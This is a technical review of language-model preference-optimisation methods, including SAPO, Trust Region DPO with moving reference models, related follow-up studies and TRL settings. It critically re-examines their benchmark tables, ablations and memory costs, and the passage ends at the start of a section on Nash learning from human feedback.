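where m is the number of tokens, so P is a typical probability for a single token of the response. The odds are P/(1 − P), and the loss for a pair is

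−log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x))

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second trains the model to give the chosen response higher odds than the rejected one. Neither term uses a reference model, which Hong and colleagues note cuts the number of forward passes per batch from four to two.

Yin and colleagues set λ to 0.05, which leaves the rejected response with very little influence. Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.5, so the factor in front of the second term's gradient is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. In the full gradient, the chosen response has a coefficient of 1 + 0.05 · 0.4/0.5 = 1.04 and the rejected one has a coefficient of 0.05 · 0.4/0.6 = 0.033. The chosen response, which neither the EMA model nor the buffer affects, therefore gets about 97 per cent of the total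 weight.

The choice of loss also changes what the averaged model does. With ORPO it only generates. With DPO it supplies the reference as well.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 7,600 prompts from Distilabel-Capybara, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. SAPO trained for four epochs with a buffer of 2,000 pairs. The evaluation used the Open LLM Leaderboard, IFEval, and two benchmarks with a GPT-4 model as judge, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers to 805 prompts beat those of GPT-4-Turbo, with and without a correction for length.

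| Model and loss | Method | Open LLM | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, corrected | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ORPO | ORPO | 66.57 | 49.69 | 7.37 | 9.65 | 8.11 |
| | SPIN | 65.24 | 48.34 | 6.96 | 14.85 | 13.58 |
| | SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 | 9.72 | 8.37 |
| Mistral, ORPO | ORPO | 64.23 | 57.78 | 7.17 | 13.63 | 10.44 |
| | SPIN | 59.51 | 44.68 | 6.84 | 12.55 | 11.11 |
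| | SAPO | 65.07 | 57.60 | 7.15 | 15.56 | 11.41 |
| Llama, DPO | DPO | 63.26 | 45.50 | 7.04 | 8.94 | 6.67 |
| | SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 | 13.19 |
| | SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 | 9.66 |
| Mistral, DPO | DPO | 63.63 | 35.33 | 7.18 | 5.41 | 21.17 |
| | SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 | 8.58 |
| | SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 | 15.08 |

SAPO has the best Open LLM average in all four groups, a respectable result for a method that generates its own rejected responses. When combined with ORPO, however, it leads plain ORPO by less than one point, and the two are nearly level on IFEval and MT-Bench. For AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates between 9 and 12 per cent, Hong and colleagues report standard errors of 0.85 to 0.98 points, which account only for the choice of prompts. SAPO's raw lead over ORPO is 0.26 points on Llama, well within one standard error, and 0.97 points on Mistral,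 about one standard error.

With Llama and ORPO, SPIN leads SAPO on AlpacaEval by about five points on either measure, which is too much for the choice of prompts to explain. With Llama and DPO, SPIN leads by 3.5 points in the raw comparison, but its answers are a quarter longer, and correcting for length reduces the lead to 0.6. Yin and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval is a poor match for their training data because most of its tasks have only one turn. That would be a reason for every method to do badly, but it doesn't explain why SPIN did better than SAPO, assuming that SPIN trained on the same conversations.

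The largest gains are on Mistral with DPO. Before preference learning, that model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 8,193 characters, compared with 1,200 for the Llama model at the same stage, and after DPO they still averaged 7,937. Answers that long suggest that the model often failed to stop. SAPO reduced the average to 2,789, so some of its nine-point gain over DPO on IFEval may come from ending answers on time. With SAPO, the raw AlpacaEval score fell from 21.94 to 15.08, while the length-corrected score doubled.

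Training length also differs between methods. The DPO baselines and the Mistral ORPO baseline trained for three epochs, and SAPO trained for four. SPIN trained for four iterations of three epochs each, or twelve passes over the prompts. Yin and colleagues chose four epochs for SAPO after looking at the benchmark results. With more training, the Open LLM average fell and IFEval rose, while MT-Bench peaked at four epochs. Choosing a setting on the same test used for the final score makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a new test.

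(One figure in the original results needs correcting. The paper gives an Open LLM average of 63.95 for the Llama model before DPO, but its six scores average 62.12. DPO therefore improved that model by about one point rather than making it worse.)

### The ablations

Yin and colleagues ran most of their ablations on Llama with ORPO:

| Variant | Open LLM | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
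| On-policy generation | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |
| Whole response generated from scratch | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
| Segments of 128 tokens | 67.05 | 50.93 | 7.15 |
| Segments of 64 tokens | 66.70 | 51.67 | 7.14 |
| 4 rejected responses per prompt | 67.20 | 47.50 | 7.24 |
| 8 rejected responses per prompt | 66.95 | 47.97 | 7.33 |

The on-policy result is the main evidence for the averaged model and the buffer. Yin and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the volatility of on-policy sampling, and say that the EMA model and buffer make training more consistent. The drop of 13.66 points on IFEval is about fifteen times the standard deviation that the Olmo 3 team found when repeating IFEval on unchanged models, so it is not evaluation noise. It could still be variation between training runs, since each variant appears to have been trained only once.

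The on-policy variant's IFEval score looks suspicious. It is 13 points below plain ORPO's, yet the same variant has the highest MT-Bench score in the table. With λ = 0.05, the rejected responses have very little weight in the gradient, so their source would have to make an enormous difference to produce such a drop. Small gradient contributions in a consistent direction can add up over four epochs, so this isn't impossible, but a second run with another seed would have been well worth doing.

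The lag is also too small to fit the explanation. The EMA model's half-life is only two steps. ORPO's learning rate was 0.000005, and AdamW, the optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about that much in one step. Over two steps that is 0.00001, or 0.05 per cent of a weight of 0.02, so the EMA model and the policy must have written almost the same responses. If the on-policy result is real, the buffer is the more likely cause, but Yin and colleagues report results only with both the buffer and the EMA model or with neither, so their ablation can't separate the two effects. The DQN team ran all four combinations of target network and buffer.

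"On-policy" has a narrower meaning in SAPO's ablation than in most comparisons, because the on-policy variant replaces only the rejected response in each pair and the chosen response always comes from the dataset. Li and Khashabi find in *SIMPLEMIX* that on-policy data is particularly effective for mathematics and coding, and off-policy data for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Because of the difference in meaning, SAPO's ablation doesn't contradict that finding.

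The other rows show smaller effects. Cutting responses into segments, rather than generating them whole, gained 0.13 on MT-Bench and lost 1.61 on IFEval. Longer segments did better on MT-Bench, and lengths above the 256-token maximum tested may do better still. Using four or eight rejected responses per prompt gave no improvement outside AlpacaEval, where four raised the corrected score from 9.72 to 10.93. *SPACE* also tested additional responses, but with a different loss, generating 50,000, 150,000 or 350,000 per iteration for the same 50,000 dataset responses. More responses helped there, though the benefit diminished in later iterations. Additional responses helped SAPO so little that a shortage of them probably wasn't limiting it, so a buffer for reusing them probably had little to offer.

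A separate ablation, with DPO, concerns the reference model:

| Reference | Llama: Open LLM | Llama: IFEval | Mistral: Open LLM | Mistral: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting model | 64.45 | 44.34 | 64.50 | 41.14 |
| Periodic copy of the policy | 64.81 | 47.05 | 64.77 | 41.47 |
| Periodic copy of the EMA model | 65.21 | 48.28 | 64.68 | 44.60 |

Both moving references beat the fixed one throughout. Yin and colleagues argue that a fixed reference ties the policy too closely to its starting point. This is plausible, since a moving reference lets the policy drift further for the same penalty. The case for averaging is weaker. The averaged reference beat the plain copy on IFEval by 1.23 and 3.13 points, but on Open LLM it was 0.40 points ahead on Llama and 0.09 behind on Mistral. Yin and colleagues conclude that smoother updates make training more stable, but these are single final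 scores, which don't measure stability during training.

On Llama, SAPO with a fixed reference scores 44.34 on IFEval, below both DPO (45.50) and SPIN (45.90), and its Open LLM average is within 0.1 of SPIN's. SAPO's IFEval advantage on Llama therefore disappears without the moving reference, even though the averaged generator and the buffer are still in place. On Mistral, SAPO with a fixed reference still beats DPO on both tests, which may again be related to answer length.

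### How often the buffer reuses a pair

The calculation for DQN's buffer applies to SAPO's as well. The replay ratio is the number of pairs drawn per step divided by the number generated, whatever the buffer's size. For a buffer of 2,000 pairs and training batches of 64:

| Pairs generated per step | Replay ratio | Steps in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | about 31 |
| 32 | 2 | about 62 |
| 16 | 4 | 125 |

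If SAPO generates one pair for every pair it draws, as its description suggests, the first row applies and each pair is used once on average. The buffer delays and mixes the pairs, and a larger buffer would only make them older when they are drawn.

At a replay ratio of 1 with uniform drawing, the number of uses per pair roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37 per cent of the pairs would leave the buffer unused. Drawing less-used pairs more often, with weight 1/(1 + n) for a pair already used n times, would reduce the unused share to about 27 per cent. Training on each new pair immediately and then discarding it would use all of them.

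By the same arithmetic, most of SAPO's lag comes from the buffer unless the batches contain several hundred pairs. With 64 new pairs per step and uniform drawing, the average pair is about 16 steps old when training uses it, and the EMA model adds about two steps. Neither delay is long, and experiments with asynchronous training suggest that DPO still works well with much staler samples.

SAPO reuses its generated samples less than SPIN does. It rewrote one segment per prompt in each of four epochs, generating 30,400 segments and using each about once. The SPIN baseline also generated 30,400 responses, one per prompt in each of four iterations, but trained on each at least three times. SAPO gets more out of the dataset's chosen responses because it pairs each one with a new rejected response in every epoch, but this benefit comes from generating during training and would not require a buffer.

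Yin and colleagues didn't vary the replay ratio, so their results don't show whether more reuse would have lowered the scores. Later self-play work doesn't show this either. The baselines in *SPACE*, for example, are SPIN and self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, none of which has an averaged model or a buffer of this kind.

### The memory cost of another copy

The buffer takes little memory. Two thousand pairs with up to 2,048 tokens per response contain at most about 8 million tokens, or about 33 megabytes at four bytes each. The averaged model takes much more. Hugging Face lists an 8B Llama 3 model at 8.03 billion parameters, and Princeton NLP's *Llama 3 Base 8B SFT ORPO* is stored in BF16, a 16-bit number format. At two bytes per parameter, one extra copy takes about 16 gigabytes, or 2 gigabytes per GPU when split evenly across the eight GPUs that Yin and colleagues used. Generation needs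 further memory for its intermediate results.

Training the policy with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 128 gigabytes in total, so the copy adds an eighth. That is manageable, but it removes one of ORPO's main attractions, which is that it needs no second model. With DPO, the averaged model needs no extra memory if it also serves as the reference. However, Yin and colleagues describe the reference as a periodic copy of the EMA model, which means holding three models in memory instead of two.

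A slower average would need more memory, because BF16 is too coarse to record its small updates. BF16 keeps only about eight significant bits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are roughly 0.00012 apart. At a retention rate of 0.999, each update moves the average by a thousandth of its distance from the policy. For a weight of 0.02, that distance would have to exceed 0.06, three times the weight itself, before the stored value changed, so the average would never move. Storing the average in 32 bits avoids the problem but doubles the memory needed to 32 gigabytes.

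## Trust Region DPO: a reference model that follows the policy

Both moving references beat the fixed one in SAPO's ablation, but SAPO also generated its own rejected responses during training. Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), from Gorbatovski and colleagues, trains on the same fixed preference pairs as ordinary DPO and moves only the reference, with the aim of reducing overoptimisation. It is named after trust region optimisation, in which an algorithm searches a limited region around its current position, moves, and then centres a new region there.

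### Two kinds of update and three losses

The soft update maintains the reference as an EMA of the policy's weights, updated after every gradient step, with α as the coefficient on the policy's current weights. The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. The main experiments use α = 0.6 and τ = 512 for the Pythia models, and α = 0.8 and τ = 32 for Llama 3.

The names "soft" and "hard" are misleading at these settings, because the soft update follows the policy much more closely than the hard one does. The soft reference's retention rate is only 0.4 at α = 0.6 and 0.2 at α = 0.8, which gives half-lives of 0.76 and 0.43 steps. If the policy moves at a steady speed, the soft reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, which is 0.67 and 0.25 steps at these two values. The hard reference gets up to 511 or 31 steps old before the next copy.

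The same updates work with any loss that has a reference model. Besides DPO, the experiments cover Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), and the versions with a moving reference are TR-IPO and TR-KTO. With m as the DPO margin, the IPO loss for a pair is

(m − 1/(2β))²

so training aims for a definite margin and pushes back if the policy overshoots it. KTO scores each response separately. Let u = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and let z be the average of u over the policy's own responses, which is β times the KL divergence. The loss is λ_w · σ(z − u) for a chosen response and λ_l · σ(u − z) for a rejected one, where the two λ coefficients set how much each kind counts.

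### What a copy does to the gradient

In the DPO gradient, the reference appears only in the pair's weight, σ(−β·m). The direction in which a pair pushes depends on the policy alone. Updating the reference therefore changes how hard each pair pushes, but not which way:

| Scaled margin β·m before a hard copy | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (policy has learned the pair) | 0.047 | 0.5 |
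| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 (policy has moved the other way) | 0.953 | 0.5 |

Copying the policy into the reference model raises a settled pair's weight in the gradient more than tenfold. It cuts the weight by about half for a pair where the policy has moved against the label, perhaps because the label is wrong. Before the copy, this second pair had twenty times the weight of the settled one, and afterwards the two count equally.

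As a simple model of how much this speeds up the margin's growth, suppose the scaled margin u grows at a rate equal to its weight, σ(−u). Reaching a given u from zero then takes u + exp(u) − 1 units of time, which is 22 units for a margin of 3 and 408 for a margin of 6. With a hard copy at 3, gaining 3 more takes another 22 units, so the total reaches 6 after 44 units instead of 408.

DPO's only restraint on the policy is this falling weight, and it depends on the distance from the reference. After a hard copy, the starting model no longer appears anywhere in the loss. The exact solution of the penalised reward problem makes the consequence clear. If training solves the problem completely k times, and copies the policy into the reference after each solution, the exponents add up:

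π_k(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

This is the solution for a fixed reference with β/k in place of β. Each copy of the policy into the reference weakens the penalty for leaving the starting model, and the penalty approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Real training stops far short of the exact solution, but copying still weakens the penalty.

The other two losses behave similarly. IPO's target margin is 50 at β = 0.01, the value used for TR-IPO on Pythia. A pair that has reached the target contributes no gradient until the policy is next copied into the reference, which puts the target another 50 away. In KTO, the gradient of a response is proportional to σ(z − u) · (1 − σ(z − u)), which has its maximum of 1/4 at u = z. Each copy sets u and z to zero, so this factor is then at its maximum for every response.

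With the soft update at α = 0.6 or 0.8, the reference should follow the policy too closely for margins to grow. Every pair then keeps a weight close to 1/2, and the method is nearly DPO without its weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that this unweighted version could make the model degenerate. That may be why α = 0.9 made both training and generation unstable. Gorbatovski and colleagues left that setting out of their tables because of the instability.

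All the paper's runs on language models last one epoch, so the policy trains on each pair only once. Any margin on a new pair comes from what the policy learned on similar pairs. A moving reference might well make second and third passes more useful, because it restores the weight of pairs the policy has already learned, but these experiments do not test that.

### The argument from curvature and leaking probability

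During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely, and this pattern motivates moving the reference model. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. The dataset contains no judgments of those responses, and Gorbatovski and colleagues associate their rise with overoptimization.

They then ask why training does not correct the decline, and look for an answer in the curvature of the loss. Writing s for −β·m, the matrix of second derivatives for one pair is

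σ(s) · ∇²s + σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)) · ∇s(∇s)ᵀ

The factors in front of the two terms fall from 0.5 and 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.047 and 0.045 at a scaled margin of 3, where the loss is almost flat. They hypothesize that if the chosen responses have started to lose probability by then, the flatness makes the decline hard to reverse, and that a copy helps by restoring the curvature.

It is not obvious that this works. Where the curvature vanishes, the gradient does too, so a settled pair no longer pushes down the probability of its chosen response. Restoring the curvature also restores the push that accompanied the decline. The argument also fits IPO poorly. According to the derivation, one of the two terms in IPO's Hessian does not shrink during training, yet on Llama 3 IPO gained more from a moving reference than DPO did.

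A toy experiment supports the claim about leaking probability. A recurrent network with three hidden units, which produces sequences of three actions, first learned three sequences by ordinary fine-tuning. It then trained for 200 epochs on a single preference pair made of two of them. Over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO with a fixed reference moved probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. When the reference was updated with α = 0.6 or by copying the policy every 8 steps, training instead raised the probability of the chosen sequence and lowered that of the seven others. KTO showed no leak with either a fixed or an updated reference.

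The toy experiment was properly repeated, unlike the larger ones, but it simplifies the problem in an important way. The network can choose from only nine sequences, and any probability outside the pair counts as a failure. A language model can respond to a prompt in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all the good responses are also outside the dataset.

### Pythia on dialogue and summaries

The first large experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on two datasets: Anthropic-HH, which contains dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Reddit TL;DR, which contains summaries of posts. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the ordinary method on 500 test prompts. The table gives wins and losses in per cent against DPO, and the remainder are ties:

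| Model | Reference update | Anthropic-HH | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4 to 32.4 | 46.4 to 41.8 |
| 2.8B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.8 to 36.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0 to 40.6 | 40.0 to 47.8 |
| 6.9B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.6 to 37.4 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0 to 36.0 | 43.8 to 45.0 |
| 12B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.4 to 34.2 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

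The soft variant loses to DPO on both tasks at 6.9B, and both variants lose on TL;DR at 12B. The settings come from a sweep on the 2.8B model, where the results are also most favourable. That sweep compared 13 settings on Anthropic-HH, and three failed to beat DPO. Copying every 64 steps lost to DPO by 51.0 to 29.6.

The significance tests for the 2.8B model treat wins and losses as independent samples, but both come from the same 500 comparisons. A sign test on the decided comparisons is more suitable. On Anthropic-HH it gives one-sided p-values of about 0.006 for the soft variant and 0.03 for the hard one. On TL;DR it gives about 0.11 for both, where the original test gave 0.049. (For the hard variant on Anthropic-HH, the test uses a second set of results, 41.8 to 34.2, which differs from the figures in the table above although the settings are the same.)

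The hard variant's results on TL;DR have a more serious problem. The dataset has 73,396 pairs, so at a batch size of 128 one epoch lasts 573 steps. A reference that changes every 512 steps therefore changes only once, with 61 steps left. The learning rate is by then near the end of its linear decay, and those 61 steps contribute only about 1.4 per cent of the learning rate summed over the run. If both runs saw the data in the same order, TR-DPO and DPO were the same model until step 512.

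Yet the headline Pythia results in the paper's introduction come from this setting, with leads of 8.4 points for DPO and 14.3 for IPO with the 6.9B model. It is hard to believe that a single late copy caused these leads, and ordinary variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation, unless the actual runs were longer than the listed settings imply. A real effect is more plausible on Anthropic-HH, because an epoch there lasts 1,256 steps, so the reference changes twice and about 38 per cent of the summed learning rate comes after the first copy.

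TR-KTO's results varied erratically with α. On Anthropic-HH with the 2.8B model, it won by 37.4 to 34.4 at α = 0.6, but lost by 75.2 to 14.0 at α = 0.7 and by 75.8 to 13.8 at α = 0.3. A smooth dependence on α would not produce such jumps, so some of these runs may have failed.

### Llama 3 on general benchmarks

The results for Llama 3 are stronger. Two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,135 pairs. The Base version started from a model fine-tuned on conversations. The Instruct version started from Meta's finished chat model and used pairs of its own responses. A GPT-4 model judged the responses on both AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

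| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
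| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

DPO gains nine points on the Base model, more than ten times the standard error of 0.8. That error covers only the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs, but the gain is still large. The gain on Arena-Hard is about five points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. On the Instruct model the gains for DPO are much smaller, and the hard variant is level with DPO on Arena-Hard.

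The scores for DPO, IPO and KTO come from the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated its set-up, but differences in code or hardware could still account for part of the gap. In their own sweep, TR-DPO scored 17.2 and 16.8 on the Base model at α = 0.1 and 0.2. These scores are close to the 18.2 from the SimPO paper, so their code does not seem to produce high scores at every setting.

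The same sweep is puzzling in another respect. One epoch of UltraFeedback lasts 478 steps, from which it is easy to work out how far each reference trails the policy on average:

| Reference for TR-DPO on the Base model | Average lag in steps | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (DPO) | 239 | 18.2 |
| Hard, every 256 steps | 120 | 20.3 |
| Hard, every 32 steps | 15 | 27.7 |
| Hard, every 16 steps | 7.5 | 26.4 |
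| Soft, α = 0.1 | 9 | 17.2 |
| Soft, α = 0.4 | 1.5 | 19.4 |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 0.25 | 27.3 |

Among the hard updates, scores rise as the lag shortens, down to about 32 steps. The soft reference at α = 0.1 has a lag between those of the two best hard settings, but it scores no better than a fixed reference.

If the team stored the reference in BF16, rounding may explain part of this, since it can stop a slow average from moving. At α = 0.1, a reference weight near 0.02 changes only when the policy's weight differs from it by more than about 0.0006. With a peak learning rate of 0.000001, a weight would typically move by no more than 0.00024 over the whole run, so many reference weights would never change. At α = 0.8, they would follow every change in the policy large enough to register in BF16. This is a conjecture, but anyone who tries a slow average should check that the stored weights move.

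The best settings are also close to the ones that fail. The soft variant's AlpacaEval score rises up to α = 0.8, but α = 0.9 is unstable. The hard variant's best interval is 32 steps, and intervals below 16 are unstable. On Pythia, even copying every 64 steps was too often. The number of copies does not explain the difference, since the Pythia run on Anthropic-HH made 19 and the best Llama run made 14. A user with a new model or dataset would have to search for the right update speed again.

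Scores on other tests changed little. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, the Base model averaged 71.2 after DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard ones. On MixEval's school mathematics problems, however, its score fell from 78.0 after DPO to 74.2 with soft updates and 72.0 with hard ones. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, did not improve, and one attack succeeded every time against every model. The moving reference evidently made the answers more appealing to a GPT-4 judge without making the model noticeably more knowledgeable.

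### Quality at the same distance from the start

A policy trained with a moving reference usually ends up further from its starting model, so differences in final scores at the same β partly reflect how far each policy moved. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore trained the 2.8B Pythia model on Anthropic-HH with several values of β and plotted quality against the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained policy. They measured quality as the average of GPT-4's ratings for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on 150 provocative test prompts.

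At small divergences, the ordinary methods and their trust region versions were about equally good. As the divergence grew, the ordinary methods got worse, while the trust region versions kept their quality up to larger divergences and reached a higher peak. The pattern was the same when the methods were compared at equal response diversity instead of equal divergence. This is the best evidence for the method, because it shows that the benefit does not come only from greater divergence. Lowering β also lets the policy diverge further, but it did not give the same quality.

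In one matched pair of runs, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 ended at the same divergence, but both the chosen and the rejected responses were more probable under TR-DPO. We would expect this if TR-DPO had shifted less probability to other responses. TR-DPO also produced the better model, so its advantage did not come from making rejected responses as improbable as possible.

In the exact solution, k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k, so the advantage must come from the path that training takes rather than the final objective, perhaps because equal weights give the easy pairs more influence. Such an advantage depends on the optimiser, the data and when training stops, and it is not guaranteed to hold in longer runs.

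A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that distance is not bad in itself if quality improves, which is fair for runs of one epoch with an evaluation at the end. But the reference no longer protects against a flaw that the evaluation misses, such as a systematic bias in the labels. In one run at α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, the policy started repeating words, a sign that it had moved too far.

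The usual training log would not show the drift, because its margins are measured relative to the current reference and return to zero with every hard copy. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO in successive stages, uses the model from the start of each stage as the training reference but always measures evaluation margins from the original base model. The same practice would suit TR-DPO. It would also help to track the KL divergence from the starting model and stop training if it grows too large.

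### Later tests of fixed and moving references

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result. Its method adds scores for the structure and uncertainty of a response's reasoning to DPO. The paper tests the method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using both a fixed reference and an EMA reference with a retention rate of 0.995, a half-life of 138 steps. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

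| Task | Reference | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Fixed | 62.4 | 0.094 |
| | EMA | 62.8 | 0.087 |
| Open-domain questions | Fixed | 44.7 | 0.102 |
| | EMA | 45.1 | 0.096 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is about five questions. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Calibration did improve slightly on both tasks. Abas and colleagues recommend the EMA reference but consider a fixed one competitive. They also report a smoother loss on GSM8K. A reference that follows the policy keeps the margins, and therefore the loss, within a narrower range, so the smoother loss is only weak evidence of more consistent training.

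Clear harm appears in Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters for three rounds of DPO, with the policy from the previous round as the reference. Between rounds the policy generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the experimenters reversed a set share of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with the starting model that each policy won, according to GPT-4.1-nano:

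| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, updating the reference to the latest policy did no harm over three rounds. With one in ten labels reversed, the third round lost part of the second round's gain, and the win rate on prompts from another dataset fell from 57.4 to 51.1. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that carry over from one policy into the next reference. The data also changes between rounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

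In the last column, the reference is a weighted average of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. This average includes the starting model, so the reference keeps some of the pull towards that model that a plain copy loses. An average with equal weights also avoided the drop at 10 per cent noise and reached 63.7 in the third round. Averaging seems to do more than filter out noise, since the learned average also gained almost seven points with clean labels.

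The same paper includes a baseline closer to TR-DPO, stepwise DPO (sDPO), which splits a fixed dataset into parts and copies the policy into the reference between parts. At 10 per cent noise, sDPO won 61.8 per cent of comparisons, against 56.8 per cent for one round of ordinary DPO. A moving reference is therefore not always harmful under mild noise, and training for three rounds on self-generated data may be riskier than updating the reference a few times during one pass over existing data.

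A frozen reference can weaken the training signal too early on pairs where it favours the rejected response. Suppose it favours that response by 20 units of log-probability and the policy still favours it by 5. The margin is then 15, and at β = 0.1 the pair's weight has fallen to 0.18, although the policy still has the order wrong. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this premature satisfaction and finds that a better reference improves stability and performance but doesn't remove the problem on such pairs. Repeated copying should reduce it, since each copy returns the weight to 1/2 and so strengthens the update towards the right order.

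### The option in TRL

TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, can update the reference model during DPO training. This option is off by default, according to *dpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the documentation.

The implementation merges the paper's two methods into one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an update that blends the policy into the reference model every `ref_model_sync_steps` steps, with weight `ref_model_mixup_alpha`. Reproducing the soft update requires an interval of 1 and a weight of 0.6 or 0.8. The hard update requires a weight of 1 and an interval of 512 or 32. Combining a weight of 0.6 with an interval of 512 gives a schedule with a half-life of 387 steps, which the paper did not test, although the settings resemble its recommendation.

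EasyDeL, another training library, has the same two settings, which default to 0.9 and 64 steps once the user turns the option on. If the 0.9 multiplies the policy's weights, as α does in the paper, the reference model becomes almost a hard copy of the policy every 64 steps. Updating at that interval raised the Llama 3 Base model's AlpacaEval score to 24.3, but gave clearly worse results than DPO on Pythia.

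Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists two restrictions on the option in TRL. It does not work with reference log-probabilities computed in advance, because they become outdated when the reference model changes, just as PEBBLE's stored rewards need relabelling when its reward model changes. It also does not work with adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model, if the set-up keeps no separate reference. Both techniques save memory by not holding a second full model during training, and a moving reference gives up that saving. On UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured only small increases in time, of 3 to 4 per cent for hard updates and 4 to 7 per cent for soft ones.

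## Nash learning from human feedback: an averaged policy as opponent

SAPO uses an averaged copy to generate training pairs, and TR-DPO uses one as the reference. Game theory gives a different reason for averaging. Preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that always trains against its latest version may then cycle without converging, while the average of its versions approaches a policy that no other policy beats.

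### A circle of three responses

Suppose three people rank three responses to the same prompt. The first ranks them C, A, B; the second B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that a group's preferences can be circular even when each person's are consistent. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences.

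Let the policy choose A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Against this policy, C wins 54.8 per cent of comparisons, A 52.4 per cent and B 42.9 per cent, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. C is the best response, so the update moves the policy halfway towards always choosing C. Repeating this rule gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | Best response | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
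| Start | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | C | 54.8% |
| After 1 update | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | B | 54.8% |
| After 2 updates | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | A | 54.8% |
| After 3 updates | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | C | 54.8% |
| Average of the first three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none | 50% |

Each new policy beats the previous one in 52.4 per cent of comparisons, but after three updates training returns to the policy it started from. No policy beats the average of the three policies in this cycle in more than half of comparisons.

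Fictitious play, a method from 1951, trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. The mixture converges to the unbeatable policy even if the individual policies keep switching. For language models, this takes a lot of memory and computation because, as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, it requires storing and running all the old policies.

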